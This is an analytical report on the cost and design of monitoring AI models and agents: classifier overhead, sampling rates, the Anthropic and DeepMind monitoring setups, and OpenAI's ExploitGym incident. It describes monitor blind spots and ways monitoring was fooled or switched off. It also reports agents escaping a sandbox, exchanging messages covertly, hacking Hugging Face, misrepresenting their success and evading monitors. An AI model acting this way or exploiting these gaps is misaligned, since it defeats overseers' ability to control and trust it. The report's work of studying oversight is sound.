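| Separate classifier, fixed at 8 billion parameters | 3.9% | 0.5% | Unchanged |
| Separate classifier, growing to 64 billion | 3.9% | 3.9% | 8 times |
| Retrained copy of the last layer | 1.6% | 0.8% | 4 times |
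| One-layer dictionary, fixed at a million features | 8.3% | 2.1% | 2 times |
| One-layer dictionary, growing to eight million | 8.3% | 16.7% | 16 times |
| Million-feature dictionaries for every layer | 533% | 267% | 4 times |

Tools made from copies of the model keep the same overhead relative to the model as it grows. A reviewer as large as the main model still does as much computation per token, and a natural-language autoencoder still writes about 500 tokens for each activation it describes. The computation needed for activation patching grows faster than the model's own, because the successor has 256 attention and feedforward steps to test instead of 128.

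Most tools cost less relative to the model as it grows, unless they have to grow too. We can't calculate from costs alone whether a larger model needs a larger classifier to classify its text accurately, or a larger dictionary to describe its activations.

### Models that use only some of their parameters

The successor in the table is dense. The developer could also reach 1.65 trillion parameters by adding experts while keeping the width, the number of layers and the 206 billion active parameters per token unchanged. This mixture-of-experts successor does no more computation per token than the example model, so no tool's relative overhead falls. The 8-billion-parameter classifier still adds 3.9% and the million-feature dictionary 8.3%.

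A mixture-of-experts design can also reduce the compute the main model needs without reducing what its monitors need. If the example model used only an eighth of its 206 billion parameters for each token, the classifier's overhead would rise to 31% and the dictionary's to 67%, although neither would use more compute. A linear probe would still add less than a millionth. Some real models use an even smaller share of their parameters, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which uses about one in 23.

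The effect is smaller if the model is also narrow, like Qwen's 35-billion-parameter mixture of experts, because probes and encoders then take fewer numbers as input. A classifier can also be a mixture of experts, as gpt-oss-safeguard-120b is. The memory a model needs grows with its total parameter count, though, so the tools add proportionally less memory to a larger model. The million-feature encoder takes up 34 gigabytes, which is 8.3% of the memory needed for the example model's parameters but only 1% of the 3.3 terabytes needed for those of its mixture-of-experts successor.

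### Whether the monitor has to grow

A classifier of fixed size saves money only if it still works. Tests of guard models (classifiers trained to recognise unsafe text) give conflicting results on whether larger ones perform better. *TRACE* (2026) compared 18 guard models on prompts, reasoning and answers and found that a larger base model consistently improved detection within a family. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) found the reverse in two families. Google's ShieldGemma scored 62.4% with 2 billion parameters and 54.7% with 9 billion. Meta's Llama Guard 3 scored 59.9% with 1 billion and 48.4% with 8 billion.

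Flagging thresholds may explain part of this disagreement. In *TRACE*, the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 was usually right when it flagged something, but it missed a lot. A guard like that scores badly on a test with many attacks, even if a lower threshold would fix the problem. Familiarity with the test questions also matters. All ten guards in the 2025 comparison did worse on 145 new prompts than on 1,300 from public benchmarks, and the most accurate guard overall had the largest drop.

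A very small guard model can perform almost as well as the best. *GLiGuard* (2026) describes one with 0.3 billion parameters whose average F1 score was 1.4 points below that of the best model compared. F1 combines recall with the share of flags that are correct. On the example model, this guard would add 0.15%, compared with 3.9% for an 8-billion-parameter classifier. The paper concludes that data quality, training and specialisation matter more than size for this task.

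Training also mattered more than model size when Oldfield and colleagues had models predict whether a user's hint had changed an answer. Without training, the four models had AUROCs of 0.64 to 0.80. With trained adapters, they had AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98, and roughly doubling the model's size changed the AUROC by only 0.01. Each model monitored itself, so the monitor was always the same size as the model it monitored.

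A better prompt can improve a monitor as much as training can. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* tested different prompts on the same monitor, Google's 26-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model. In one test, a tool returned text containing a malicious instruction, which the agent either obeyed or ignored. When prompted to judge the intent of the whole conversation, the monitor had an AUROC of 0.52, barely better than guessing, presumably because the malicious text appeared in both kinds of transcript. When prompted to judge the agent's current action, it had an AUROC of 0.985. The second prompt also required fewer calls, because the monitor scored only the agent's messages. On a different attack, in which the user splits a harmful task into innocent-looking requests, the second prompt's AUROC was only 0.008 lower than the first's.

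A developer who had seen only the first result might have paid for a larger monitor when asking a different question was enough. But Gemma also wrote most of the text in the transcripts, so the experiment doesn't show how well a weak monitor works on a stronger agent.

Kale and colleagues (2025) found in *Reliable Weak-to-Strong Monitoring of LLM Agents* that a weaker model could monitor a stronger agent with the right scaffolding, the software that selects what the monitor reads and combines its judgements. Scaffolding adds computation if it makes the monitor read the transcript several times, but a monitor a tenth of the agent's size can read everything three times and still do less than a third of the agent's computation.

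Other evidence, including OpenAI's tests of its own monitors, favours larger monitors. *Thinking Out Loud* (2026), a study of deception in negotiations between models, cites an analysis of weaker overseers supervising a stronger system. The overseers succeeded less than 52% of the time when the system was 400 Elo points stronger than the first overseer. Elo is a rating scale from chess, where a 400-point advantage means an expected score of about 91%. The scale treats oversight as a contest, which fits an agent trying to evade its monitor much better than it fits a chatbot answering a question about weapons.

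Cost has also kept researchers from finding out what the largest monitors can do. *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (2026) set out to compare five models as monitors for agents that covertly pursue their own goals. The researchers dropped Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 as too costly. The other three, GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, did about equally well, but the comparison can't show whether the more expensive models would have done better.

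A larger monitor adds little if it catches only what the main model would have refused. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) found that monitors and models both tend to mistake explicit wording for harm, so they miss the same politely worded harmful requests. Training a monitor on reworded requests reduced this problem but had trade-offs on harmless text. Suppose a model refuses 80 of 100 harmful requests, and a monitor flags those 80 plus 10 of the other 20. The monitor's recall is 90% overall but only 50% on the requests the model would have answered. If the next model refuses 90, including the 10 that only the monitor used to catch, the same monitor adds nothing, although it has the same recall and uses as much compute as before.

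Probes partly avoid the need for a larger monitor as the main model grows, because they use the main model's internal representation of the text. In preliminary tests described in *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025), probes on Google's Gemma 3 27B recognised harmful prompts better than several separate language models and guard models. When a developer builds a more capable model, a probe on it can use the added capability for almost no extra computation, though the developer still has to train the probe.

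For known kinds of harmful content, these results suggest that a developer can keep the classifier's size roughly fixed and put the effort into training data. An agent's misbehaviour is harder to judge, so it seems safer to assume that the monitor must become more capable as the agent does. No published experiment appears to have measured how much larger the monitor must be. Measuring this would require testing monitors of many sizes on agents of increasing capability and finding the smallest monitor that reaches a given recall on each agent.

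### Whether the dictionary has to grow

Gao and colleagues tested this on a series of models that shared GPT-4's design. With 32 active features per token, larger models needed more features to reach the same reconstruction error. Their error also fell more slowly as the dictionary grew, so the gap between small and large models widened as the target error was lowered.

A larger model also seems to store more for a dictionary to describe. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) measured how well language models recalled facts. Among 16 dense models with 1 to 405 billion parameters, recall improved by about the same amount each time the parameter count doubled. The trend also held across 28 models, including mixtures of experts, when the researchers counted all the parameters instead of only the active ones.

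If the number of features also follows total size, mixture-of-experts models are the worst case for dictionaries. The successor with 1.65 trillion parameters would need eight million features per layer but do only as much computation as the original 206-billion-parameter model. Encoding one layer would add about two-thirds to the model's computation, four times the overhead for the dense successor. But facts and features aren't the same thing, so the evidence that features follow total size is indirect at best.

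Dictionaries also may not need to grow this much. Gao and colleagues kept the number of active features at 32, but a larger model may have more to represent at each token. Allowing more active features would reduce the error with almost no extra encoder computation, though the longer lists of features would take more time to interpret.

Monitoring for a fixed task may not require more numbers to describe the activations as the model grows. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* compared each model's activations with those for 600 reference prompts, which gives one number per reference prompt. These 600 numbers worked almost as well as the original activations for detecting unsafe answers, on models with activations 2,048 to 4,096 numbers wide. The AUROC fell from 0.965 to 0.949 on one dataset and from 0.886 to 0.875 on another. The models had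 only 3 to 8 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for frontier models.

Developers haven't made their dictionaries grow with their models. Google DeepMind's 2025 collection has the same range of dictionary sizes for its smallest model as for its largest, which has 100 times as many parameters. The developer probably chose those sizes based more on its budget or researchers' convenience than on what the models need.

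Monitoring overhead therefore depends as much on the developer's purpose as on the model's size. A developer who monitors a thousand selected features can keep the same number for a larger model, so the overhead falls from 0.008% on the example model to 0.002% on the dense successor. A dictionary meant to reveal unexpected problems has to cover whatever the model has learned, so it is likely to grow. Nobody seems to have measured whether the number of safety-relevant features grows as fast as the number of other features.

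A larger dictionary's share of training compute depends on how much text the main model is trained on. With eight times as many features and twice the width, the dictionary takes 16 times as much computation per training token. By the trend for GPT-4, it also needs almost four times as many tokens, so the total rises about 62-fold. If the developer trains the successor on eight times as much text as the example model, the successor's training compute rises 64-fold and the one-layer dictionary's share stays near 0.17%. If the amount of text stays the same, the share rises to about 1.3%.

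### More text, at a lower price

Overhead can fall while the total bill rises, because developers process far more text every year. Google's *I/O 2026* (2026) reports that the company processed over 3,200 trillion tokens a month in May 2026, up from about 480 trillion a year earlier and 9.7 trillion two years earlier. Volume therefore grew roughly 49-fold in the first year and sevenfold in the second. Business customers' direct use of Google's models also rose. Google's *Alphabet earnings Q3 2025* (2025) puts it at 7 billion tokens a minute, and *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026) reports nearly 32 billion a year later.

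The workload of a fixed classifier that reads all this text depends more on traffic than on the main model's size. If traffic grows sevenfold, so does the classifier's work, even if a larger main model makes its overhead look smaller by comparison.

The falling cost of computation offsets much of the growth. Alphabet's *2025 Q4 Earnings Call* says that Google cut the unit cost of serving its Gemini models by 78% over 2025, through improvements to the models, efficiency and utilisation. If monitoring costs fell at the same rate while traffic grew sevenfold, the bill for a fixed classifier would rise by only about half:

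7 × 0.22 ≈ 1.5

This estimate is rough because the traffic and cost figures cover different 12-month periods and Alphabet doesn't define the unit. Some of the gains also come from using chips more fully, and those will end once the chips are fully used.

A monitor with a fixed task can also become cheaper as newer small models learn to do work that once required larger ones. Anthropic got a threefold saving from a newer Haiku-based classifier and better software. A reviewer that has to keep up with the latest agents benefits less, because its developer will probably use each improvement to make it more capable instead of cheaper. Its cost then depends mainly on how capable it has to be.

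How much a monitor has to read also depends on whether the extra tokens come from more conversations or longer ones. A monitor reads seven times as much when there are seven times as many conversations. But if agents' transcripts become seven times as long instead, a monitor that rereads everything at fixed intervals without a cache reads about 49 times as much. Google's totals don't distinguish between the two.

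Staff costs do not fall the way computing prices do. If the invented service handled seven times as many conversations, the cost of having staff review false flags would rise from $42,000 to about $290,000 a day. The cascade's computing cost would rise only from $1,100 to $1,700 a day if unit costs fell by 78%. To keep the number of reviewers constant, the developer would have to cut the false positive rate from 0.05% to about 0.007%, or have software clear more of the flags.

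### Rebuilding the tools for each release

Some costs depend on how often a developer releases a model. Google announced two new Gemini models in July 2026, according to its *Q2 2026 earnings call* (2026), and launched another, Gemini 4 Neon, in November. With each completely new model, the developer has to rebuild or adapt its probes and dictionaries, but not its text classifiers.

Rebuilding dictionaries for a popular model takes little compute compared with serving it. EconoTimes' *Google Says Gemini 4 Neon Processed 100 Trillion API Tokens* (2026) reports that Neon reached that total less than three weeks after launch. The example model would need about 56 million TPU v4 chip-hours just to read that many tokens. Training a 16-million-feature dictionary for one layer takes 46,000 chip-hours, or less than 0.1% as many. Dictionaries for all 64 layers would take about 1.8 million, or 3%.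 A model that only a few researchers use may never process enough text to make the compute for a dictionary small by comparison.

If staff took three weeks after launch to label data, choose thresholds and test a probe, a model whose use grew as fast as Neon's would process about 100 trillion tokens before the probe was ready. The developer can avoid this by starting the work before release, but that can delay the launch.

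The reference-prompt method could shorten this work for probes. The developer runs the new model once on the reference prompts, with no new labels, and uses the old probe unchanged. Running 600 prompts of 500 tokens each would take the example model about ten minutes of chip time, compared with the 19 hours estimated earlier for a new probe's training prompts. On average, the transferred probes kept at least 85% of the original probes' margin above chance in AUROC. On the two safety datasets, probes transferred using the best method for choosing the source model had AUROCs of 0.864 and 0.836, compared with 0.949 and 0.875 for probes trained on the new model.

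That is a substantial loss for a live monitor, and transfer sometimes failed even when the new model's activations contained the necessary information. A transferred probe may be most useful temporarily, while staff train a new one. It also takes more computation than an ordinary probe, because it compares activations from every layer with those for all 600 reference prompts. If the probe checked every token, this would add about 0.3% to the example model's computation, or 0.15% to the dense successor's.

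Staff time is likely to remain the main cost of a new probe, whatever the size of the model. It's harder to check how overhead has changed in practice, because OpenAI's figure of 20% and Anthropic's estimates of 23.7% and roughly 1% come from different monitoring systems. No developer appears to have published the overhead of one unchanged system on successive models.

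## How do organisations decide how much to monitor?

OpenAI's 20% and Anthropic's 1% differ so much partly because OpenAI was monitoring its own agents, while Anthropic was monitoring its customers' conversations. Every developer has to choose which models, workloads and harms to monitor, whether to check every case or a sample, whether to block actions or review them later, and how many people will handle alerts. These choices depend on each other, since there is little point in paying for a monitor that flags thousands of cases a week if staff only have time for fifty.

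### What Anthropic reads inside the company

Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026 describes how the company monitored its own staff's use of Claude up to mid-July. Monitors did most of their checking offline, reading logged transcripts after the agent had acted. The table shows the sampling rates given in a security blog's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

| Internal traffic | Monitor | What the monitor reads | Share checked |
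|---|---|---|---|
| Common agent software, when the model reasons at length | Claude Opus 4.6 | Only what the agent wrote | All |
| Other use with lengthy reasoning and signs of tool use | Claude Opus 4.6 | Only what the agent wrote | 5% |
| Tool calls that could have an impact, from common coding-agent software | Claude Opus 4.8 | The prompt and what the agent wrote | 25% |
| Other requests with signs of tool use | Claude Opus 4.8 | The prompt and what the agent wrote | 0.2% |
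| Everything else | Claude Opus 4.8 | The prompt and what the agent wrote | 0.02%, not consistently |

*Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), adds that Opus 4.8 also reads whatever the Opus 4.6 monitor flags, so the two form a cascade. Both are weaker than the most capable models they watch (Diario TI, 2026). The monitors look for deception, sabotage of the assigned task, serious departures from what the user wanted, weakened security and attempts to hide from monitoring. They also look for anything that contributes to any of eight routes to catastrophe, such as a model copying itself out of the company.

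Cost probably explains much of the pattern in the table. For example, the million-token agent job described earlier has 200 steps and costs $22.70 at Sonnet 5's prices. The agent writes 100,000 tokens, which a monitor with the same prices can read for 20 cents. But each step's prompt contains the whole transcript so far, so a monitor that reads the prompt at every step reads about 100 million tokens, which costs $200 without a cache. Reading 25% of the steps with their prompts costs $50, and reading 0.2% costs 40 cents, which is still twice the price of reading everything the agent wrote. Anthropic's real costs are surely lower, because the 25% rate applies only to tool calls that could have an impact, and because a cache or a shorter context window saves a lot.

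Sampling with prompts also covers a larger share of text than the sampling rates, because a passage from early in a job appears in many later prompts. If three of those prompts each have a 25% chance of selection, the monitor has a 58% chance of reading the passage. This is presumably why about half of all tokens from agent software reached the prompt-reading monitor at some point.

Some activity had no chance of being selected for review. Anthropic left out some uses other than coding, some employees, and steps in which the agent called no tool, on the theory that such a step can't do damage. thezvi objects that an agent can plan or try to persuade the user in those steps, and argues that every output should have at least a small random chance of review. That seems right, and it seems inexpensive. Anthropic concedes that a model with enough understanding of its situation could predict some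 of the gaps, and that there were simple ways to turn the monitoring off. When Anthropic asked its models to guess the most important weaknesses, they didn't name these. This is only mildly reassuring, since a model that intended to use a weakness would have a reason not to mention it.

David Rein of METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI systems, also found gaps when he spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's monitoring early in 2026. According to Diario TI, he found that changing one software setting made review much less likely, that a bug left calls to subagents unread, and that very basic manipulation could fool the monitors. Anthropic fixed the bug within a day. According to a correction to Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), the red-teaming described in the update covered one key component rather than the full system.

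METR also found a case where the monitor did better without the model's chain of thought. In an incident involving Mythos 5, the monitor flagged about 1% of the model's actions when it could see the chain of thought and about 50% when it couldn't, apparently because the reasoning gave a justification that the monitor accepted. OpenAI's tests found that access to the reasoning usually helps, so one incident isn't a good reason to leave it out, but it does support checking some transcripts both ways, at least where the agent's actions alone look alarming. The second check adds little cost because the transcript is shorter without the reasoning.

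### From flags to people

Anthropic's staff read about 50 trajectories a week, each the record of one agent's work. A second stage gets the number down to this level by filtering out common false positives, and summarises what is left. According to thezvi, this stage cuts false positives about 185-fold but in two cases also discards most of the true positives.

If the filter worked equally well in daily use, and nearly all flags were false, the first stage would be flagging around 9,250 trajectories a week. At ten minutes each, reading them all would take 39 people full time, while reading the 50 left after filtering takes one person little more than a day. The filter therefore saves a lot of staff time, but it lowers recall. Suppose the monitors read 25% of the cases of some kind of misbehaviour and flag 90% of what they read, and the filter keeps 45% of those flags. Staff would then see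 about 10% of the cases, so publishing only the 90% figure would be very misleading.

People also misjudge the flags they do see. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes the company's checks on its reinforcement learning environments, the tasks and software in which a model practises. By spring 2026, staff were producing environments faster than the company could vet them, and a person had to decide on each one that was flagged. Anthropic froze all changes for about a month in April and flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for problems, including tasks that were broken or that rewarded cheating. Reviewers had dismissed some correct flags as false positives, so flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. This mistake is to be expected from people who see mostly false flags, and a better monitor doesn't fix it unless a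 larger share of its flags are correct.

### Google DeepMind's three measures

In June 2026, Google DeepMind published its plan for controlling its own agents. According to Diario TI, the plan treats agents like potentially disloyal employees and borrows from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hacking methods. Under the plan, DeepMind would judge monitoring by coverage, detection and response time.

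Coverage, recall and response time all matter. With 90% coverage and 80% recall, a monitor catches 72% of misbehaviour. But if the harm takes ten minutes and staff take a day to respond, the monitor prevents none of it, though it may help prevent the next case. A developer can also use these figures to decide which measure to spend on. In this example, raising coverage from 90% to 100% would catch another 8% of cases, as would raising recall from 80% to about 89%.

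DeepMind says that a prototype reviewed about a million coding-agent tasks after the fact. Most of what it flagged came from misunderstandings or excessive zeal, with no sign of hostile intent. The prototype became the basis for a live monitor of Gemini Spark, one of Google's agents. John Flynn, DeepMind's head of security, told the magazine *Fortune* that parts of the plan were already in use, but the company hasn't said which. METR has published reviews of OpenAI's and Anthropic's monitoring, but Diario TI found no comparable review of DeepMind's.

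### Blocking actions or reviewing them later

Offline review can come very late. When METR reviewed Anthropic's August report in October, it found that human review lagged by days.

Anthropic started doing more of its monitoring in real time after its models broke into outside systems during cybersecurity evaluations. Before that, it had monitored some high-risk evaluations live but usually reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. It then built a classifier to detect a model probing its test environment aggressively, trying to escape from it or unexpectedly reaching the internet. If the classifier flags an action, it blocks the action before the tool runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also extended its offline monitoring to most of the internal agent use it had not covered before, so the rates in the table are probably out of date.

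Blocking actions requires a much lower false positive rate than flagging them for review. If a classifier wrongly blocks 0.1% of harmless steps, and its errors are independent, it will interrupt 18% of harmless 200-step jobs. An offline monitor with the same error rate would only add false alarms to a review queue, where a second model could remove most of them. Blocking is therefore best suited to narrow rules with clear violations, such as an agent reaching a network it shouldn't. Monitors can't detect with the same confidence that an agent has misled its user, so those cases are better left for review.

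OpenAI points out that safeguards that block actions also limit what it can learn about how a model would act without them. Anthropic modified the version of the classifier it uses in reinforcement learning to avoid teaching the model in training to evade it. It paused its higher-risk environments for several weeks while it built the new version, and some stayed paused because they needed manual review or a further update.

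### What a random sample can find

If a monitor reviews each incident independently with probability p, the chance that it sees at least one of k incidents is

1 − (1 − p)^k

The table applies this to rates that Anthropic and OpenAI have used.

| Sampling rate | Incidents for an even chance of seeing one | Incidents for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3 | 9 |
| 5% | 14 | 45 |
| 0.2% | 347 | 1,151 |
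| 0.02% | 3,466 | 11,512 |

When an organisation monitors a small fraction p of its traffic, about 0.69 ÷ p incidents must occur before it has an even chance of catching at least one, so halving the monitoring rate doubles that number. Missed detections raise it further. If a monitor detects only 80% of the incidents it checks, a monitoring rate of 0.2% is effectively 0.16%, and an even chance takes 433 incidents instead of 347.

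The formula depends on what counts as one draw. If an agent makes 100 requests during a single incident and the developer samples 0.2% of requests, the chance of reading at least one of them is 18%. The monitor may then recognise the incident from the prompt, which contains the earlier steps. For traffic that the developer has excluded, p is zero, so the monitor won't see any incidents there, however many occur.

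Monitoring a small share of sessions is enough to detect common problems when traffic is heavy. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. It found severe cases of agents misrepresenting their success in about 2% of sessions and of agents evading monitors in about 2%, though the two groups may overlap. A random sample of 5%, or 430 sessions, would contain about nine with each problem. A 0.2% sample would contain 17 sessions and have only a 29% chance of including a given problem even once. In a service with a million sessions, though, a 0.2% sample would contain about 40 cases of each, enough to notice the problem and roughly estimate how common it is.

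A 0.2% sample has a 499 in 500 chance of missing an incident that happens only once. OpenAI says that rare failures may take prolonged observation to detect, and that some may never appear in routine traffic. It therefore gives auditor agents considerable compute to provoke failures by changing a task or its environment and adapting the next attempt to the model's response. That seems a better use of compute than raising a 0.2% sample to 0.4%, at least for failures that would be disastrous even once.

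### Looking where problems are likely

A developer can usually catch many more incidents by sampling more heavily where it expects trouble than by sampling at random. Suppose 1% of traffic contains half of all incidents, and the developer has the budget to review 0.2% of traffic. Random sampling gives each incident a 0.2% chance of review. If the developer samples only from the risky 1%, it reviews a fifth of that traffic, and the average incident has a 10% chance of review. It then has an even chance of reviewing at least one incident after seven have occurred, instead of after 347.

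The gain from targeting over random sampling equals the share of incidents in the chosen traffic divided by that traffic's share of the total, here 50% ÷ 1%, or 50 times. This depends on guessing correctly where incidents occur. If the chosen 1% contained only 0.1% of incidents, targeting would find a tenth as many as random sampling. Incidents outside the chosen traffic also have no chance of review.

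Developers can limit this risk by choosing some of the traffic they review at random. If a tenth of reviews are random, the average incident's chance of review falls only from 10% to about 9%, while traffic outside the risky group gets a 0.02% chance. Even that low rate lets the developer discover a common problem outside the group. OpenAI similarly sends 5% of unflagged traffic to its reviewer model, which is a much higher rate.

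Organisations can also pick out risky traffic by how users react, rather than by type of workload. OpenAI uses reasoning models to find conversations in which the user's mood got worse and to judge whether ChatGPT did something wrong to cause it. These conversations were roughly twice as likely as others to contain problems with the model's behaviour. That halves the number of conversations a judge has to read per problem found, before counting the cost of finding the unhappy users. But if a tenth of conversations went this way, they would contain only about 18% of the problems. Users also tend not to get upset about things they haven't noticed, so this signal is little help in detecting a model that deceives them successfully.

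OpenAI has also built a sampling method called LASER (Logistic Augmented Sampling over Embeddings, Recursively). An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text. OpenAI says LASER combines logistic classifiers with reasoning models to find the most valuable data for evaluating safety. The name suggests a loop in which a reasoning model judges a small sample, a logistic classifier learns which embeddings tend to go with problems, and the reasoning model then judges the texts that the classifier scored highest.

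Such a loop is attractive because the classifier, like a linear probe, is almost free. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 contains a problem, and the classifier can pick out a group in which problems are 30 times as common. The reasoning model then reads about 333 conversations per problem instead of 10,000. But the classifier can learn only from problems that somebody has already found. A first round of 1,000 random conversations has about a 10% chance of including a problem this rare, so the developer would have to start with a larger sample, invented examples or cases from elsewhere.

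A developer also can't estimate how common a problem is directly from targeted samples. It can correct for the targeting by counting each case found as 1 divided by its chance of selection. A case from traffic sampled at 20% then counts as five, and one from traffic sampled at 0.02% counts as 5,000, so the estimate varies widely when few cases come from the 0.02% traffic.

### Spending most where the harm would be worst

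The harm that monitoring can prevent matters more than how likely a problem is. Suppose the million-token job has a one-in-a-million chance of causing $10 million in damage, or $10 on average. A monitor that reads the whole cached transcript every 10,000 tokens costs $11.90, so it isn't worth running if it saves $6 by preventing 60% of the damage. A monitor that reads only new text costs $2, so it is worth running if it saves $3 by preventing 30%. If the agent instead works on a system where an accident is ten times as likely, the two monitors save $60 and $30, and the more expensive one is the better choice.

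In practice, nobody knows these probabilities well. Anthropic's Risk Report, for example, rates its main risks in words such as "low" and "very low". The calculation also leaves out who bears the harm. A developer pays the full cost of monitoring, but most of the damage from a serious accident would probably fall on other people, so a developer that counted only its own losses would monitor too little.

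Still, the idea of spending unevenly has an encouraging consequence. The usual objection to expensive safety measures is that a developer who adopts them will lose to one who doesn't. This assumes that the developer pays for them on every action. If it treats 0.1% of actions as critical and spends 100 times the normal amount on them, its total cost is

0.999 × 1 + 0.001 × 100 = 1.099

or about 10% more than before. A hundredfold budget could pay for several independent monitors, a more thoroughly tested model and a person to approve each step.

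The developer first has to recognise the critical actions, and even a small error rate can greatly increase the cost. A classifier with 99% recall and a 1% false positive rate selects about 1.1% of all actions, most of them harmless, and total cost more than doubles. Even at a false positive rate of 0.1%, the overhead is about 20%, compared with 10% if the selection were perfect. Critical actions that the classifier misses get no extra protection.

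A developer can avoid much of this by arranging the work so that critical actions happen in only a few places. Companies already do this with payments, which a few employees can make and everyone else has to request. If only one heavily monitored agent has permission to change the training code, the developer doesn't need a classifier to recognise such changes. This arrangement fails if an agent acquires access that nobody gave it, as OpenAI's agents did in July. It also doesn't help with harm spread across ordinary work. One of Anthropic's eight routes to catastrophe is a model that does slightly poor work across much of its safety research, and the problem would not be confined to any 0.1% of its actions. To catch that kind of harm, a developer needs some cheap monitoring of everything, in addition to the heavy monitoring of critical actions.

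### Competitors and customers

A 20% overhead amounts to a short delay because computing gets cheaper so quickly. At the rate Google's serving costs fell in 2025, savings would offset the overhead in about six weeks. Pauses may be harder to accept, since a rival can use the time to release a model first. The Next Web reports that OpenAI announced its two-week training pause days after Anthropic had argued that its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary. Two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed its own pause in higher-risk environments. Anthropic also said that the world would benefit from a lawful and verifiable way for the whole industry to slow down, which would remove the competitive disadvantage of pausing first.

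OpenAI has promised not to charge customers for its monitoring, so the company and its investors bear the cost. OpenAI doesn't expect to make a profit before 2030. Andrew Freedman, of the AI safety group Fathom, thought the effort looked genuine but said market pressure would partly determine how long it lasted. The promise concerns internal research. If a developer monitored its customers' agents as closely, its monitoring costs would grow with its sales, and it would find it harder to keep them out of its prices.

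Blocking requests can also reduce revenue, because customers may leave if the model keeps refusing legitimate work. Anthropic has dealt with this by offering the same model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 has classifiers that block prohibited cyber activity. Mythos 5 runs without those safeguards and is available only by invitation, so Anthropic chooses its users carefully instead of checking every request. Anthropic has also passed some of the cost of monitoring to the organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards. It has asked all of them to monitor the model's thinking, actions and network traffic continuously, and to stop the exercise if the model goes beyond its permitted scope.

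### Privacy terms

Some customers pay for an agreement that the developer will not keep their data. A real-time classifier can still check each of their requests, but the developer cannot review the transcripts later or connect a request with one from last week.

Organisations may need to examine requests together to detect misuse, because each request in a hacking campaign or the development of a biological weapon may look harmless by itself. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, attackers have also used a customer's stolen account or access key against that same customer, and Anthropic caught several of these attacks only by looking across many requests. For this reason, the company is moving towards keeping data for 30 days on its most capable models, including for customers who had chosen no retention. The post predicts that some heavily regulated customers will leave.

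Storage costs barely affect how much an organisation decides to monitor. The hypothetical service's ten million daily conversations would produce about 80 gigabytes of text, at four bytes per token. Storing 30 days of that text would cost around $50 a month at the disk price assumed earlier.

Keeping transcripts also lets a developer run checks later that it failed to run at the time. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how a wrongly applied setting disabled both the biological classifiers and the record of their flags for outside contractors. Anthropic still had the transcripts, so it was able to use Claude Sonnet 5 to read every message the contractors had sent over the eleven months. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams. Only 62 didn't come from red-teaming, and Anthropic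 found no evidence of concerning misuse in them. If the messages averaged 200 tokens, reading them all would cost about $53,000 at list prices, which is modest for a review of eleven months of messages. However, a check this late couldn't have stopped any misuse.

Users' settings also limit research. OpenAI searches for worsening moods only in the conversations of users who let it use their data to improve its models. If people with something to hide are more likely to refuse, the sample will contain fewer of the cases a misuse team most wants to find, and a bigger computing budget can't correct for that.

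### Guidance and promises

The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) has a companion report on agents that gives developers ten principles, including auditability, runtime assurance and human oversight. These principles are guidance rather than law, so developers can decide how far to follow them.

Anthropic has set itself a more demanding goal in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities. It plans to reach what it calls an "eyes on everything" state by the time its models can greatly accelerate AI research. Anthropic would then keep central logs of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people and models.

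A 0.2% sample is far from that. If Anthropic had a monitor read the full prompt at every step of the million-token job, the monitor would cost about $22 even with caching, nearly as much as the agent itself. The company will probably need a cheaper first check, like the probes it already uses to screen customers' conversations.

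## Has cost been the reason that incidents went unseen?

OpenAI and Anthropic both had serious incidents in 2026 that their monitoring missed or caught late. They have published enough about the causes to check whether a shortage of computing power was among them.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test called ExploitGym escaped their sandbox, the isolated environment they were supposed to work in. They searched online for answers to the test, and used exposed passwords and unknown software flaws to break into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

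OpenAI ran chain-of-thought monitors on much of its other work but not on these evaluations, according to its *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). It also left out the classifiers that block hacking, because it wanted to measure everything the models could do. That is a good reason to leave out a classifier that blocks, but it doesn't explain the missing monitor, which could have alerted staff without affecting the test.

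In August, OpenAI said it had chosen what to monitor by perceived risk, concentrating on work that combined advanced models with access to tools, sensitive systems and networks. ExploitGym gave an advanced model tools and told it to exploit software, but OpenAI presumably ranked it as lower risk because it trusted the sandbox, which it had tested. OpenAI mentioned compute only when describing the wider monitoring it introduced afterwards.

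Staff also had warnings from other sources. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) describes how agents turned Artifactory, a service that supplies software packages, into a message board where they exchanged discoveries. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using the board, as well as cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a security tool flagged an agent scanning the network. Responders traced the scan to ExploitGym and found the message board, but the on-call staff advised that the test didn't have to stop.

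On 5 July, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of Artifactory. OpenAI rebuilt it and resumed the tests on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet within about a day. They broke into Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July. OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in on 20 July, 55 days after the first sighting.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. More compute wouldn't have changed the decision on 27 June, but a different kind of monitor might have. Network scanning looks normal in a test that asks for hacking, but the agents' reasoning was much harder to mistake for ordinary work. One agent wrote of the attack on Hugging Face, "This is arguably unauthorized."

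### Replaying the incident

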